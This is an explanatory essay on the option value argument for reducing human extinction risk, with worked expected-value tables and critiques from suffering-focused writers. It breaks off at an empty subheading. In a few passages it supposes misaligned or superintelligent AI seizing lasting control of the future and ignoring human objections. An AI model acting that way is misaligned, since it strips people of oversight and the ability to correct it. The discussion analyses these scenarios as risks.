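# The option value argument for reducing extinction risk and its critics

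## Why survival might keep humanity's choices open

The option value argument is a case in moral philosophy for reducing the risk of human extinction. Most arguments for that goal assume that humanity's future will probably be good, but this one is addressed to people who doubt it. Its defenders point out that later generations will know more than we do about the facts and perhaps about ethics. If those generations find that things are going badly, they can change course or choose to end humanity, whereas nobody can undo an extinction. On this view, even a pessimist has a reason to keep humanity going for now.

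The doubt has serious defenders. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2023) discusses several in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*. David Benatar holds that human lives are not worth starting because of the suffering in them, and that a world with no more conscious life would be better. Todd May takes seriously the idea that human extinction would be desirable because of what people do to animals. Derek Parfit asked whether the good in all of history would outweigh the bad. He leaned towards yes, but only on the ground that our descendants *might* make the future very good, which Mogensen notes is much weaker than saying they will.

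In the philosophy master's thesis *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, Siebe Rozendal (2019) notes that pessimists and optimists both judge extinction by comparing it with what would happen otherwise. Nobody knows what would happen otherwise, so the comparison has to use the future's expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes' values, weighted by probability. Part of the uncertainty is factual. The rest is moral uncertainty (uncertainty about which moral view is correct), which would remain even if we knew every relevant fact about the future.

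Suffering-focused views matter especially here. They give preventing suffering much more weight than creating happiness, so on these views a future with a great deal of both can be worse than no future at all. People who hold them worry most about s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, for instance through the spread of a cruel or careless civilisation into space. Even people who reject these views cannot ignore them entirely. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue in *Moral Uncertainty* that anyone unsure about ethics should give relieving suffering some extra weight, because some plausible views rank it above promoting happiness and no reasonable view ranks it below.

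### Option value in economics

The underlying idea comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied whether to develop land when development is irreversible and better information about its consequences will arrive later. They showed that the prospect of learning strengthens the case for waiting.

*Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's manual on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a government deciding what to do with a forest. The government can clear the forest for farming now, commit to preserving it forever, or preserve it for the moment and decide again later. It knows the value of farming but not whether the forest contains something precious, such as useful genetic material. Suppose the government waits and finds out. If the forest is precious, keeping it yields 320 in total and clearing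 it yields 140, so the government keeps it. If the forest is ordinary, keeping it yields only 60, so the government clears it for 140. Waiting therefore yields 80 more than permanent preservation if the forest is ordinary, and the same amount if it is precious. Whether waiting is also better than clearing the forest at once depends on how much farm income the government loses by delaying.

Economists call the gain from waiting "quasi-option value" because "option value" already had another meaning in their field, tied to people's aversion to risk. Quasi-option value doesn't depend on that aversion, so even a decision-maker who cares only about average outcomes gains by waiting. Philosophers writing about extinction have dropped the "quasi" and use "option value" to mean the extra value of keeping a choice open until more is known, rather than settling it now.

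For an option to have value, the decision-maker must be uncertain which course is better, one of the courses must be irreversible, and the decision-maker must be able to learn something later and act on it. People tend to overlook the need to be able to act. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord illustrate it with an ice-cream seller deciding whether to rent a stall by the beach. A perfect weather forecast is worth $5 to him because he would save the rent if rain were forecast. But the forecast is worth nothing if he is too lazy to rent the stall in any weather.

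In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) defend the original result against a critic and stress that irreversible development can still be the right decision when its benefits are large enough. They also agree with the critic that quasi-option value is not a separate benefit to be estimated and added to the others. A proper analysis already includes it by allowing for later decisions, and it corrects the mistake of leaving those decisions out. Similarly, someone whose estimate of the future's value already allows for wise descendants correcting their mistakes has included the option value of avoiding extinction, and would count it twice by adding it separately.

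Their paper also describes cases where only the irreversible step yields the information, as when an oil company has to drill to learn whether there is oil. The case for holding back is then weaker. Extinction is not such a case, since it would leave nobody to learn anything, but space settlement might be. If the only way to discover whether a settled galaxy goes well is to settle one, a civilisation that waits on Earth may learn less than it hoped.

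### The calculation

Let *V* be the value of the future if humanity survives, and count extinction as 0. In the ideal case the formula is:

option value = E[max(*V*, 0)] − max(E[*V*], 0)

E stands for expected value. In the first term, survivors learn *V* and then choose the better of the future and extinction. In the second, someone has to choose now, knowing only the average of *V*. The difference is the value added by choosing later. It has the same form as the OECD's measure, which is the value of waiting minus the value of the better of the two commitments available today.

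Suppose the future has a 0.4 chance of being worth +100 and a 0.6 chance of being worth −100. The expected value of survival is then 40 − 60 = −20, so a person who had to decide today would prefer extinction, which is worth 0. Now suppose that survivors always stop the bad future before it starts. The 0.6 chance of −100 becomes a 0.6 chance of 0, and the expected value of survival rises to +40. The option value is 40, the difference between this and the 0 from choosing extinction today.

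It depends heavily on how unsure one is about the sign of *V*. With the same stakes of plus and minus 100:

| Chance that the future is good | Expected value with no later choice | Expected value with a perfect later choice | Option value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −80 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | −20 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 80 | 90 | 10 |

In the bottom two rows, the option adds value but doesn't change the decision, because survival was already the better bet. The option changes the decision only in the upper part of the table, for pessimists who admit they might be wrong. The table does not cover someone who is certain that only suffering matters. For that person, *V* can never rise above 0, so the first term of the formula is 0 and learning more facts creates no option value. Moral uncertainty could still create some, if there is a real chance that the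 person's ethics are mistaken.

All these figures assume that the later choice is perfectly reliable. Survivors must recognise a bad future in time, be willing and able to stop it, and never stop a good one by mistake. In the first example, if they stopped the bad future only one time in three, the expected value of survival would return to exactly 0 and the option would be worth nothing. Critics object most strongly to this assumption, because the worst futures may be the ones nobody can stop.

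### MacAskill's version and Bostrom's

William MacAskill made the argument in 2014 in almost exactly the same form as the table. He wrote that if humanity survives, "we always have the option of letting ourselves go extinct in the future", and added that a large cut in population might be more realistic. Rozendal quotes the line in *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, a separately circulated section of the thesis. MacAskill's case rests on the size of the stakes, the permanence of extinction, and an expectation of moral progress. He reasons that humanity has improved its ethics before, so in a few centuries it should have better evidence about whether its own continuation is a good thing.

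In his small model, someone is 80% confident that adding new people to the world is bad and 20% confident that it is good, with each life counting for one unit either way. If humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species, another two million years, at ten billion lives a century, about 2 × 10¹⁴ people are still to come. Letting humanity die out now then has an expected benefit of 1.2 × 10¹⁴ units. But if 300 years of research would settle the moral question for certain, waiting has an 80% chance of adding 3 × 10¹⁰ lives that should not have existed, an expected loss of 2.4 × 10¹⁰ units. It also has a 20% chance of saving a future worth 2 × 10¹⁴ units, an expected gain of 4 × 10¹³, which is more than 1,600 times the expected loss.

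That margin gives the model some protection against the objection that different moral views have no common unit. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord warn that conclusions drawn from moral uncertainty can depend on how one compares the scales of rival theories. Here the pessimistic theory would have to give each life over 1,600 times as much weight as the optimistic theory does before waiting three centuries became a bad choice.

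The assumption of certainty after 300 years is more fragile. MacAskill concedes that research will never deliver certainty, but replies that even a 1% chance of a changed view outweighs the delay, because the people of the next few centuries are a tiny share of all who might live. This reply works if the change is big enough to alter the decision. *Moral Uncertainty* gives a method for checking this, using the example of a foundation choosing between malaria nets and better conditions for hens. If the foundation's leader thinks philosophical argument gets such questions right 90% of the time, consulting it is worth $2.3 million of a $10 million budget. At 70% it is worth nothing, since neither answer would change where the money goes. Applying the same method to MacAskill's extinction model, with errors equally likely in both directions, gives half the original gain if the research is 90%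 reliable. At 80% or below there is no gain, because a favourable verdict would no longer lift a starting credence of 20% above one half. The case for waiting therefore requires either considerable confidence in future moral research or several rounds of it.

The foundation example comes from the book's chapter on moral information, which keeps MacAskill's 2014 approach but leaves out the extinction case and the discussion of keeping options open. According to a footnote in the chapter, the formula for the value of moral information assumes a perfectly rational agent who acts on her own best judgment, but a civilisation is far from being such an agent.

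Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) made a more ambitious case a year before MacAskill, under the heading "Keeping our options alive". Bostrom argues that we may be confused about what is valuable and may not yet be able to imagine the best outcomes. If so, he says, there is great option value in preserving, and ideally improving, humanity's ability to recognise value and steer towards it. He illustrates the danger of choosing a future too early with a reliable genie who offers humanity any future it likes. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they could choose a deeply flawed future because it looked best at the time.

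Before humanity makes such choices, Bostrom wants it to have far greater intelligence, knowledge and soundness of judgment than we have, a far greater ability to solve global coordination problems, and far greater technology and resources. He also wants it to get there without corrupting its values, and preferably to improve them. Coordination and technology widen the range of available futures, better judgment helps people foresee what each would be like, and uncorrupted values lead them to want the good ones. Bostrom does not assume that survival alone leads to this state. He warns that technology could doom a civilisation if it arrives ahead of insight and coordination, and he concludes that we must prevent any existential catastrophe, which includes the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects as well as its extinction.

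### Narrow and broad options

MacAskill defends a narrow option, in which survivors can stop, or at least shrink, and one could add a decision not to expand into space. Bostrom defends a broader option, in which survivors can steer towards any better future within their reach. The broader option is worth at least as much because it includes stopping. In the first example, if survivors could turn the −100 future into one worth +50 rather than only cancel it, the expected value of survival would be 40 + 30 = 70 instead of 40.

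The broad option is worth more than the narrow one, but it depends on stronger assumptions. The narrow option requires only one collective decision, though an enormous one. The broad option requires our descendants to have lasting wisdom and control, and the more of these we assume they will have, the less reason there was to expect a bad future in the first place. The argument then starts to merge with the ordinary optimistic case for survival, and it becomes hard to avoid the double counting of benefits that Fisher and Hanemann warned against.

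Rozendal's reconstruction of Bostrom's argument, narrowed to extinction, helps to locate the disagreement. It runs as follows:

1. We are profoundly uncertain about our ultimate aims.
2. If we are, there is great option value in preserving, and ideally improving, our ability to recognise value and steer the future accordingly.
3. So there is great option value in preserving and improving that ability.
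4. Preventing extinction preserves, and ideally improves, that ability.

The conclusion is that preventing extinction has great option value. In the thesis, Rozendal accepts that the future is uncertain and that extinction is practically irreversible. (Another intelligent species might evolve on Earth, but nobody could choose this in response to new information.) Rozendal criticizes the second premise because option value also depends on a future ability to choose, but much of what Rozendal says counts at least as heavily against the fourth. Humanity must survive for our descendants to use great power wisely, but survival does not ensure that they will. If humanity survives but is unwise or divided, it has not preserved the ability to choose that the argument needs. Rozendal concludes that the option value of preventing extinction is small, as Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz had in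 an essay the year before.

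## How Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimated the option value of survival

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept the logic of the option value argument, but they judge the resulting value "fairly moderate" and call it small in the abstract. Their overall conclusion, that reducing extinction risk has positive expected value, rests mainly on other arguments.

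The decision Brauner and Grosse-Holz have in mind is whether to settle space. They expect nearly all future beings to live in futures with space settlement, because space has room for far more beings than Earth. Those futures therefore hold nearly all the value or suffering at stake. In this part of the essay, they count a universe that nobody settles as worth 0.

### A narrow definition

Brauner and Grosse-Holz use "option value" only for the gain when future agents see that settling space would be bad and therefore don't do it, or stop before going further. They write "agents" because digital minds or other successors of ours might make the decision. This is a narrow option like MacAskill's, except that it doesn't require extinction, since humanity could stay on Earth.

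Fisher and Hanemann warned against double counting. Brauner and Grosse-Holz avoid it by using the narrow meaning of option value, because their general estimate of how well the future will go already accounts for agents who learn and adapt. They still discuss option value separately because people easily overlook it.

The narrow definition also supports their claim that this value is very unlikely to be negative. Giving later agents more choices can do harm, because they may have worse values than ours or understand less. But the option of declining to settle space would do harm only if altruistic agents declined when we would, on reflection, have wanted them to go ahead, which Brauner and Grosse-Holz find hard to believe. Rozendal is less confident about the option of extinction, because a small group could use it even when the future looks excellent.

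### What future agents would need

Leaving the decision to future agents makes sense only if they would decide better than we would. "Better" here means closer to our reflected preferences, the moral preferences we would hold after ideal reflection with full information. Future agents could decide better if they had better values, judged more accurately what space settlement would be like, or were more willing and able to act on moral reasons.

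Brauner and Grosse-Holz's case for future agents having better values starts from the fact that values change. We find many of our ancestors' moral views disgusting, and they would have felt the same about ours. People in every period tend to think their own values are obviously correct, so Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that we should be less sure of ours than we feel. Values can change without improving, and they concede that a lot depends on how ideal reflection works and on what ethics ultimately is. But they set a fairly low bar, since future agents only have to come closer to our reflected preferences than our present, unreflected preferences do.

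Better judgement about the facts is easier to expect, because future agents should have more science, better forecasting methods and perhaps greater intelligence. They might find out how much value or suffering the universe already contains, which bears on whether spreading into it would do any good. Their knowledge can also make up for a difference in values. If we care only about some good X, while future agents care equally about X, Y and Z, we might still get more X by letting them decide, because they would understand the consequences much better.

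Future agents would then have to act on what they know. Brauner and Grosse-Holz compare this to dieting, where people often know what is right but don't do it. Refusing to settle space might mean giving up enormous profits, so moral concerns would have to make up a large enough share of what future agents want. They would also need to coordinate. Unless a single authority controlled everything, every group able to launch would have to hold back, since any one of them could start settling space alone. To use made-up figures, if a thousand groups could launch and each independently had a 99.9% chance of holding back, the chance that all of them would hold back is only about 37%.

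Brauner and Grosse-Holz think future agents will probably surpass us in knowledge, rationality and coordination, and in a considerable share of futures they may also surpass us in values and unselfishness. But surpassing us isn't enough for them to leave space unsettled for moral reasons. They must pass some threshold, which may be high, in every one of these respects. For example, a civilisation that understands settlement would go badly, and agrees that this matters, will still settle if it can't restrain its own companies, whatever progress it has made in science and ethics.

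Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that "a little bit of progress doesn't help", which is true of one civilisation making one decision. But nobody knows how high the threshold is, so any progress raises the chance that future agents will clear it. Settlement would also take a long time, so agents who cleared the threshold late could still decline to go further. Partial progress therefore adds some option value in expectation, though less than it would if every improvement counted directly.

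A more serious problem is that the futures that clear the threshold are mostly good ones. Agents who would choose not to settle the galaxy for moral reasons are decent, and if they did settle it, they would probably do so with some care. Their refusal therefore prevents a fairly small harm. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect most future suffering to come from indifferent or malicious agents, such as misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend). Those agents would make a worse decision about space than we could make today. "Option value doesn't help in the cases where it is most needed", Brauner and Grosse-Holz write. A later post, *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, quotes their essay in arguing for work against s-risks.

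### A worked example

Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate the option value of survival in a footnote, using numbers they describe as made up. They assume a 50% chance either way on two questions. The first is whether ideal reflection would lead us to a suffering-focused view (they write "disvalue-focused") or to a balanced view that also values creating good things. The second is whether good or indifferent agents will control the future. Good agents have exactly the preferences we would have after reflection, while indifferent agents care about things that mean nothing to us and ignore what we care about.

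| | Indifferent agents settle space | Good agents settle space | Good agents have the option to decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering-focused view is right | −100 | −10 | 0 |
| Balanced view is right | −5 | 100 | 100 |

The option changes only one entry, from −10 to 0, because good agents decline to settle if they discover that the suffering-focused view is right. If the balanced view is right, they settle and the value remains 100. Indifferent agents settle in either case. The loss of 10 is presumably small because good agents would share the suffering-focused view and would prevent most of the suffering even if they settled.

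Brauner and Grosse-Holz don't average these values. Each of the four combinations has a 25% chance, so without the option, survival has an expected value of (−100 − 10 − 5 + 100) / 4 = −3.75. With the option, it is (−100 + 0 − 5 + 100) / 4 = −1.25. The option raises the expected value of survival by 2.5, but survival is still worse than extinction. By the OECD's measure, the option therefore has no value to someone in this position.

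The argument would still fail if the option prevented a larger harm. If good agents would have caused −50 instead of −10, the final figure would still be −1.25. The figure is negative because of the harm from indifferent agents, who account for 105 of the 115 units of possible loss in the example.

The result depends on how likely good agents are. The next table varies that probability and keeps each moral view at 50%. Its figures are calculated from Brauner and Grosse-Holz's invented numbers and do not appear in their essay.

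| Chance of good agents | Expected value without the option | Expected value with the option |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | −28.1 | −26.9 |
| 50% | −3.75 | −1.25 |
| 52% | −1.8 | 0.8 |
| 75% | 20.6 | 24.4 |
| 100% | 45 | 50 |

The option changes the expected value of survival from negative to positive only if the chance of good agents is between about 51% and 54%. Below that range, the value is negative even with the option, and above it, the value would be positive anyway. The range is narrow because good agents would do little harm even if they settled space. If they would have caused −50 on the suffering-focused view, the range would be 51% to 68%. The example therefore depends heavily on the claim that agents good enough to refrain from settling space would also have settled it well. If good agents are certain, the option removes all the downside because the only possible outcomes are 0 and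 100.

The example also assumes that good agents always identify the right moral view. If they are unsure, declining to settle makes sense only when they are more than about 91% confident in the suffering-focused view, because declining saves 10 if that view is right and gives up 100 if the balanced view is right. Agents who declined with less confidence would do more harm than good in expectation, so option value could turn negative even if nobody had backwards values. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's argument about the sign of option value does not cover this possibility. However, it would require overconfidence, which agents wise enough for the rest of the argument should mostly avoid.

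### The estimate of 0.07

Brauner and Grosse-Holz also modelled these considerations quantitatively. Their model gave an option value of 0.07 when the 90% confidence interval for the value of the future ran from −0.9 to 0.9, in arbitrary units. They do not state the model's inputs in the text of the essay, such as the probability that future agents clear the threshold or the shape of the distribution, so readers can't tell from the text which assumption matters most to the result.

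Comparing 0.07 with the value of a perfect later choice gives a sense of its scale. The comparison assumes that the future's value follows a normal distribution centred on zero, which Brauner and Grosse-Holz don't state. A 90% interval of ±0.9 then implies a standard deviation of about 0.55. A civilisation that settled space only when the result would be good would gain about 0.22 compared with deciding today. A flat distribution from −1 to 1 has the same 90% interval and gives 0.25. On either assumption, 0.07 is a little under a third of what perfect choosers would gain. That is a larger share than in the worked example, where the option removes only about 9% of the expected harm.

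An option value of 0.07 could change the decision for someone who thinks the future is slightly bad. Adding it to an estimate of −0.05, for example, gives 0.02. But an estimate of −0.3, which is still well inside the interval, would rise only to −0.23, leaving survival clearly worse than extinction. Both examples assume that the option is worth the same to people with different estimates, which is only roughly true. The description "fairly moderate" seems about right for an option value of this size.

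### Moral doubt and doubt about future agents

Brauner and Grosse-Holz stress that their estimate depends on a person's moral and factual views. They expect more option value for people who think their moral views would change considerably on reflection, and for people who think future agents will understand the world much better than we do.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz also think the option value of survival depends on why someone is unsure about the future. Someone may be unsure because they can't tell whether reflection would lead them to a suffering-focused view. If they are otherwise optimistic about future agents, they can expect those agents to be better informed about which moral view to take, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz see a lot of option value in survival. But if someone is unsure because future agents might well not be altruistic, they see no option value in leaving the decision to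 those agents.

In the worked example, which uses invented numbers, survival without the option is worth −4.5 to someone who is certain that good agents will be in control but 95% confident in the suffering-focused view. This person should therefore prefer extinction. With the option, survival is worth 5 to the same person. But the option adds nothing for someone who is certain of the balanced view and doubts only whether the agents will be good. This is true whatever the chance of good agents, because good agents would have no reason to use the option and indifferent agents would not care to.

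Brauner and Grosse-Holz describe this as a contrast between moral and empirical uncertainty, but the option to decide later also helps with some empirical doubts. How much suffering the universe already contains and what life in a settled galaxy would be like are both empirical questions, and good agents could investigate them and act on the answers. The option is useless against one empirical doubt, whether the agents in control will care about the answers at all.

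## The objection that the worst futures leave no choice

For suffering-focused writers, the main doubt is about who will control the future. Lukas Gloor explains why in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* (2018). Gloor uses "downside-focused" for views on which the main priority, given the facts about our world, is to make bad outcomes less likely. These include suffering-focused views and some views concerned with inequality or thwarted preferences.

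Such views focus on the very worst outcomes. Gloor imagines that 10% of possible futures carry on much like the present, with all suffering confined to Earth. In another 10%, space settlement goes wrong and produces suffering on a cosmic scale. Turning every future of the first kind into a paradise would prevent far less suffering than cutting the chance of the second kind by one percentage point, because a settled universe has room for far more victims. A future can count as an s-risk even if most of its inhabitants thrive, because the total suffering is still enormous if 1% of an astronomically large population suffers greatly.

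Gloor was replying to people who thought that a small credence in more optimistic moral views, perhaps 1% to 20%, was enough to make extinction risk a top priority. They reasoned that our descendants could work out ethics later and, if the suffering-focused view won, choose not to colonize space or do so with extreme care. Gloor answers that under this policy people would act on suffering-focused ethics "in precisely the one instance where it is least needed, and never otherwise". If careful altruists who are willing to change their minds control the future, they have already avoided most of the bad outcomes. Gloor worries that events will pass a point of no return by accident and that compassionate people will not be in charge afterwards. Leaving the problem to later generations does nothing to prevent this, and by then it may be too late to act.

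In October 2023, a writer using the name Winston quoted this passage in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, and made the same point more bluntly. Winston asks why a dystopia would be so dystopian if its inhabitants could reflect carefully and agree to stop.

Neither writer recommends making extinction more likely. Winston concludes that some effort should go into improving the future on the assumption that humanity survives. Gloor says people with downside-focused views should not increase extinction risk, citing moral uncertainty and cooperation with people who hold other values. He also accepts work to prevent extinction as part of a fair compromise between moral views.

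### How reliable survivors would have to be

Take the earlier example, with a 0.4 chance of +100 and a 0.6 chance of −100, and let *r* be the chance that survivors stop a bad future before it does its harm. The expected value of survival is then:

40 − 60(1 − *r*) = −20 + 60*r*

In the original example, survival breaks even when *r* is one third, but the required value rises quickly as the good future becomes less likely. For someone who gives the good future a 0.3 chance, *r* must be above 57%, and at 0.2 it must be above 75%. If survivors would also wrongly stop one good future in ten, the threshold in the original example rises from 33% to 40%.

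Survivors could stop more than the required third of bad futures and still prevent too little harm, because some bad futures are much worse than others. Suppose the 0.6 chance of a bad future consists of a 0.5 chance of a mild one worth −40 and a 0.1 chance of a terrible one worth −400. The expected harm is still 60. If survivors stop the mild one 60% of the time and never stop the terrible one, they stop half of all bad futures but prevent only 12 of the 60 units of expected harm. Survival is then worth −8. So *r* has to measure the share of expected harm that survivors would prevent, and Winston claims that they would prevent least where the harm is greatest.

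*Extinction risk reduction has little option value* gives a reason to expect that the worst futures would leave no choice. Rozendal sorts possible future versions of humanity by whether they could change course and whether they would want to if the future looked bad. The ability to change course includes coordination as well as technology.

| | Would want to change a bad course | Would not want to |
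|---|---|---|
| **Able to change course** | Option value exists, but the future probably looks good already | No option value: humanity is powerful but unwise |
| **Unable to change course** | No option value: humanity sees the problem but can't act together | No option value |

Only the top left cell contains option value, and most of the futures people fear lie in the other three. Rozendal allows for some exceptions but expects them to be rare. For instance, a wise and powerful humanity might still find good reason to think that the future would go better without it, and have no less drastic way to improve matters.

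In the table, *r* is the share of bad futures in which survivors are both able and willing to change course, and estimating it from all possible futures can make it too high. Suppose survivors are able and willing in half of all futures, and that 30% of those futures head somewhere bad, compared with 90% of the others. The overall chance of a bad future is still 60%, but only a quarter of the bad futures contain people who would stop them. With *r* at 25%, survival is worth −5. In this set-up, *r* reaches one third only if able and willing populations head for a bad future at least half as often as other populations do. Gloor, Winston and Rozendal would all expect that ratio to be much lower.

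Brauner and Grosse-Holz noted that the argument is stronger for people who trust future agents but suspect that the suffering-focused view is correct. Gloor finds this case less convincing, mainly because he doesn't share that trust.

### How the choice could disappear

The causes of large-scale suffering that Gloor finds in history fit the table well. Economic competition and conflict make it hard for people to act together even when they all dislike the result. Indifference, hatred of outsiders and sadism make people unwilling to act. Factory farming, one of Gloor's examples, continues although societies have the power to end it.

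Anthony DiGiovanni argues in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* that if space settlement begins before humanity has reflected enough on its values, the distances between the resulting civilisations could severely reduce their ability to coordinate on s-risks or any other moral priority. DiGiovanni cites Gloor and MacAskill's 2022 book for this point. The galaxy is roughly 100,000 light years across, so sending a message from one side to the other and getting a reply would take about 200,000 years. Brauner and Grosse-Holz worried about getting every group to hold back before anyone launches. After launch, a civilisation that regrets settling space can stop its own expansion but may be unable to stop others from expanding.

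The choice could also pass to AI systems whose goals have nothing to do with human values. Gloor thinks superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than humans) could keep control of the future for millions or even billions of years and would probably settle space, because more resources help with almost any goal. It might create suffering minds without malice, for example as components of its own computing systems or in detailed simulations of evolution. Whether such minds could suffer is controversial, but Gloor thinks even a 5% chance that they could matters at this scale. In such a future *r* is close to 0, because the humans who might object have no power and the AI has no reason to stop.

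This kind of extinction also breaks an assumption of the calculation, which counts extinction as 0. If an AI displaces humanity and then settles space itself, the risk of astronomical suffering remains. Gloor therefore thinks that work on aligning AI with human values is probably good even on downside-focused views. His main worry about such work is a near miss, in which people with good intentions build a definition of suffering into a powerful AI too early and leave out, say, the minds of insect-like digital beings that they would have cared about after more thought. That example is a problem for Brauner and Grosse-Holz's assumption that agents decent enough to hold back would also settle space well, because decent agents could still make a mistake that they can't undo.

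The general name for this danger is lock-in, a state in which values, institutions or control over resources can no longer change. People can worry about lock-in without giving suffering special weight. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, starts from the view that the long-term future matters enormously and argues that futures in which humanity survives could differ greatly in value. It lists several decisions that could become permanent within our lifetimes, including those about creating a world government, the legal rights of digital beings and the division of resources in space.

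The paper's example of a dictator with permanent control over the world undermines the hope that later generations will do better because they know more. The dictator might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or might choose never to learn it for fear of changing their mind. People with less power could similarly bind their resources to a fixed purpose or arrange never to hear arguments that might persuade them.

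Lock-in also limits how long humanity has to choose. MacAskill's 2014 model allowed 300 years for moral research. If, for illustration, each century carried a 30% chance of locking in humanity's course, the chance that the choice would still be open after three centuries would be 0.7³, or about 34%. Even if survivors who still had a choice always used it perfectly, *r* would only just exceed the one-third threshold.

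Measures against extinction can also cause lock-in. In another case from *Beyond Existential Risk*, forming a strong world government would remove a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism, but it would also permanently entrench authoritarian control and lower the value of the future by 5%. If survival without the world government is worth 100, the expected value is 95 with it and 99 without it. The world government is therefore the worse choice even though it makes survival more likely, and someone who valued survival because it keeps options open would have an additional reason to reject it.

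### Survivors who choose badly

So far the objection has been that survivors won't be able to choose, or won't care. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, argued in a comment under Winston's post that humans might keep control, reflect at length and still do things he considers terrible. They might accept enormous s-risks for enormous benefits, punish wrongdoers or heretics severely, or value free will above preventing harm. Tomasik thinks the option value argument works best when he is keeping his own options open, and even then he might become selfish or lose his ideals. Humanity as a whole is a different agent, and he expects it to often choose the opposite of what he would.

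How much this matters depends partly on what one thinks ethics is. Someone who believes that moral questions have correct answers can treat the considered verdict of wiser people as evidence. If those people reflect for centuries and reject the suffering-focused view, perhaps it was wrong. Someone who thinks that moral values are only a person's own commitments has no such reason to defer, and should count the verdict as a failure of *r* like any other. Even if moral questions have correct answers, the verdict is good evidence only if the reflection was good. Wei Dai, another commenter on the post, has argued elsewhere that most people lack the cognitive capacity and the philosophical tradition to reflect on their values well, and that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. If Dai is right, a later consensus might be due more to persuasion or status than to moral insight.

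Magnus Vinding pointed out in another comment that open options include bad ones, such as losing control and bringing about a worst-case future. He calls this "option disvalue". In the running example, a 10% chance that survivors turn the good future into the bad one would lower the value of survival by 8 and raise the required *r* to 47%. But this too may be double counting, because the original 0.6 chance of a bad future may already include the futures that people ruin by their own choices.

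Vinding also doubts that humanity will ever hold a "long reflection", a proposed period for working out its values before doing anything irreversible. His *Research vs. non-research work to improve the world* argues that this would seem to require strong limits on what people may do, and that civilisation is more likely to follow its immediate interests. Bad values could also prevail if malevolent people took over the process. He concludes that there is no substitute for reflecting now. His doubts are a strong objection to versions of the argument that need centuries of orderly research, but a weaker one to the hope that people will notice a particular disaster in time.

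### How much of the option survives

Gloor himself thinks that option value raises the importance of reducing extinction risk "quite a bit", and that it is highly relevant for anyone with a reasonably large credence in views that prize good futures. One of his three reasons is that some risk of suffering would remain even after long reflection, so wise successors would still have something to prevent. This shows that *r* is above 0, but only in futures that wise successors already control.

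His second reason is that our descendants may make discoveries that change which risks matter. Because the universe looks empty, Gloor thinks humanity is more likely to cause astronomical suffering than to find any it could prevent. Future work on infinite ethics (how to compare outcomes that contain infinite amounts of value) or anthropics (how to reason from the fact of one's own existence) might reverse that judgement. A compassionate civilisation in space would then do more good than we now suppose. His third reason is that if many people come to hold optimistic moral views after reflection, the future will probably contain more of what those views value.

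These last two reasons raise the value of the good future without making survivors better at stopping a bad one, but a higher value can matter just as much. If the good future in the running example is worth 130 instead of 100, the required *r* falls from 33% to 13%. At 150 it falls to 0, and survival breaks even without the option.

One reply that does bear on *r* draws on an argument that *Beyond Existential Risk* considers and largely rejects. People benefit less from each extra unit of wealth they spend on themselves, while the appeal of spending on moral causes fades much more slowly. In a vastly richer future, even people with weak moral motives might therefore devote most of their resources to doing good. If so, the wish to avoid a terrible future would be common. But some selfish desires don't fade with wealth, such as the desire to live as long as possible, and the wish to be richer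 than everyone else has no limit when many people share it. People might also spend their moral budget on a mistaken cause, such as building endless temples to a favoured god. The argument still gives some reason to expect more motivation than the bleakest accounts allow, since few people are wholly indifferent to suffering. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives a more optimistic view of people's ability to avoid a terrible future, at least where competition is the threat. It predicts that future people will understand the evolutionary pressures on their society and be able to coordinate against them.

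Gloor gives another reason *r* could be higher, although he doesn't present it as a defence of option value. He estimates that a large biological or nuclear catastrophe has roughly an 80% to 93% chance of only delaying space settlement, because survivors would probably rebuild. The rebuilt civilisation might have worse values or a worse geopolitical situation, in which case preventing the catastrophe would leave a better civilisation to shape the future. Gloor thinks things would more likely than not be worse after a recovery, but he isn't confident, and he tentatively judges that the benefit of avoiding this doesn't outweigh the added chance of settlement.

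Dai complained mainly that the title of Winston's post might lead readers to think that keeping options open is a bad aim in general. The objection that the worst futures leave no choice applies most directly to the narrow option of stopping. On Bostrom's broader version, if survivors could again turn the −100 future into one worth +50, the expected value of survival would be −20 + 90*r*, and the required *r* would fall to 22%. The actual *r* should also be higher, since a society that would never agree to end itself might agree to ban a cruel practice. But reform still needs someone with power who wants it, so the broad version helps with futures that are bad through ignorance or neglect, and hardly at all with those controlled by an indifferent AI or a permanent dictator.

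In a reply under the post, Winston discussed a version of the argument in which people prevent lock-in soon so that later generations can deal with s-risks. This strategy is better than relying on survival alone because it aims at *r* directly, though Winston notes that even an undesirable lock-in could sometimes prevent something worse. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests ways to prevent lock-in, such as temporarily banning claims on resources in space, having major treaties lapse unless governments renew them, and dividing power among the institutions that govern advanced AI.

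The running example roughly compares the value of such work with that of preventing extinction. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving and *r* is 50%, survival is worth 10. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.1 to the expected value of the future, while raising *r* by one point adds 0.54. As long as humanity is more than two-thirds likely to survive, a point of *r* is worth more than a point of survival, whatever the starting value of *r*. The comparison leaves out how hard each point is to gain, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

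## Whether preventing extinction is good without the option value argument

Brauner and Grosse-Holz found that option value is small, so they needed other grounds for thinking that preventing extinction is good. They looked at what future agents will value, what might replace humanity, whether there is suffering elsewhere that our descendants could relieve, and what else efforts to prevent extinction achieve.

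### Extrapolating from the present

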